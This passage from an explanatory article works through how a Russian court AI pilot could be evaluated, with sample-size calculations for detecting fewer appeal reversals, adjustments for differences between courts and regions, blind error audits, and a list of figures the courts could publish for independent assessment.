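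Time is the main obstacle. According to CNews, the pilot is planned for the first quarter of 2027, and all courts are to get access in the next quarter. The regional tests already under way may give the court a head start, but on this schedule the pilot itself allows at most three months of comparison. A party to a civil case normally has a month to appeal, and the appeal court then needs time to hear the case, so many of the pilot's rulings would still be under appeal when the rest of the country received the tools. Krasnov's vaguer date would give an evaluator more time if it means a delay.

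### How many rulings the test needs

Reversals are rare, so it takes many rulings to show that they have become rarer. If the starting rate is 5%, a fall of 15–20% would lower it to 4–4.25%. In a sample of 1,000 rulings, that means about 40 reversals instead of 50, a difference that chance alone often produces.

Researchers usually plan a test to have 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and a 5% chance of reporting an effect if there is none. The number of rulings needed in each group is roughly

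n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the reversal rate without the tool and p₂ the rate with it. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power.

| Fall in the reversal rate | Rulings per group | Rulings per group, allowing for differences between courts |
|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 4% | About 6,700 | About 20,200 |
| From 5% to 4.25% | About 12,300 | About 36,800 |

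The last column is needed because rulings from the same court resemble one another. They come from the same few judges, and the same appeal court reviews them. A hundred rulings from one court therefore provide less information than one ruling from each of a hundred courts. The column is based on the assumption that each court contributes 200 rulings and that courts' reversal rates typically differ from the average by about two percentage points. The sample then has to be three times as large, with about 100 to 185 courts in each group.

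Krasnov said "no more than" 5%, so the true rate may be lower, which would make the test harder. If the starting rate is 3%, the figures in the middle column rise to about 11,500 and 20,900.

Russia has more than enough rulings for this, but too few regions. At 490 cases a month each, 26 justices of the peace deal with over 12,300 cases in a single month. But if regions' reversal rates typically differ from the average by 0.7 percentage points, ten regions provide no more information than about 10,000 independent rulings, even if the evaluator reads every ruling from those regions. Comparing the first ten regions with the next eleven could therefore detect a fall in the reversal rate to 4%, but would often miss a fall to 4.25%.

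Measuring each region before and after the trial starts removes differences between regions that stay the same from year to year. Regions will still vary in how they change, and the earlier data are needed to find out by how much.

An evaluator could also have experts read a random sample of rulings, without knowing which ones AI had helped to draft, and count the errors. Unlike reversals, this count would include mistakes that nobody appealed. In the Los Angeles audit of debt cases, 4% had a defect serious enough to block the judgment. To show that a tool had halved such a rate to 2%, experts would have to read about 1,140 rulings drafted with the tool and as many drafted without it, before allowing for differences between courts. At half an hour per ruling, this would take one person about seven months. Detecting a smaller improvement would require a much larger sample, so an audit like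 this is best for detecting large effects, good or bad.

### What the courts have published

No evaluation of the trial was publicly known by early December 2026. The only published result was still the 6,900 hours of transcribed audio, although the St Petersburg courts have drawn first conclusions, so some assessment exists inside the court system. According to РИА Новости, Krasnov said in his speech to the heads of regional courts on 1 December that the new technologies save time and effort, but he gave no figures.

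The courts could publish most of what an outsider needs without revealing anything about a particular case:

| Task | Figures to publish |
|---|---|
| Hearing records | Word error rate by type of hearing; errors left in signed records; minutes of correction per hour of audio; parties' objections, and how many of them judges accepted |
| Search and analysis of case files | Share of wrong answers; contradictions missed; false alarms |
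| Draft documents | Share of drafts that judges changed, and how; time from opening a draft to signing it; errors that reviewers later found |
| Services for the public | Applications that the service approved and the court then returned |

Correction time also needs a baseline. Secretaries would have to note for a few weeks how long they spend on a record without the software. Courts that have not yet joined the trial can still do this, but none will be able to once every court has the software.

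The figures should be reported separately for each language model, because an average could hide one that is much worse than the others. Each result should also include the version of the tool tested, since an error rate measured on a search tool would be weak evidence of how well an agent that replaces it works.

Reporting results by type of party would show who benefits. Suppose AI cuts the time for issuing a payment order from eight days to five, but judges still take ten days to get to a debtor's objection. The average case would be faster, but only creditors would gain. Error rates could also differ between people with and without a lawyer, or between hearings with and without an interpreter.

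The AI centre also develops the projects, so someone else should do the analysis. A university could publish its plan before it sees the data, stating which outcomes it will compare and what result would count as failure. Without such a plan, an evaluator with seven targets and 21 regions to choose from can nearly always find a combination that looks good.

Outsiders can already attempt a rough evaluation. The Judicial Department publishes court statistics, including half-yearly figures, and the press has published the list of regions. But the first ten regions began on 6 May, so their figures for the first half of 2026 combine about four months without the software and two months with it. The regional totals also include courts that may not be taking part. The department could solve both problems by publishing monthly figures for each court, along with a list of the participating courts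 and their start dates.
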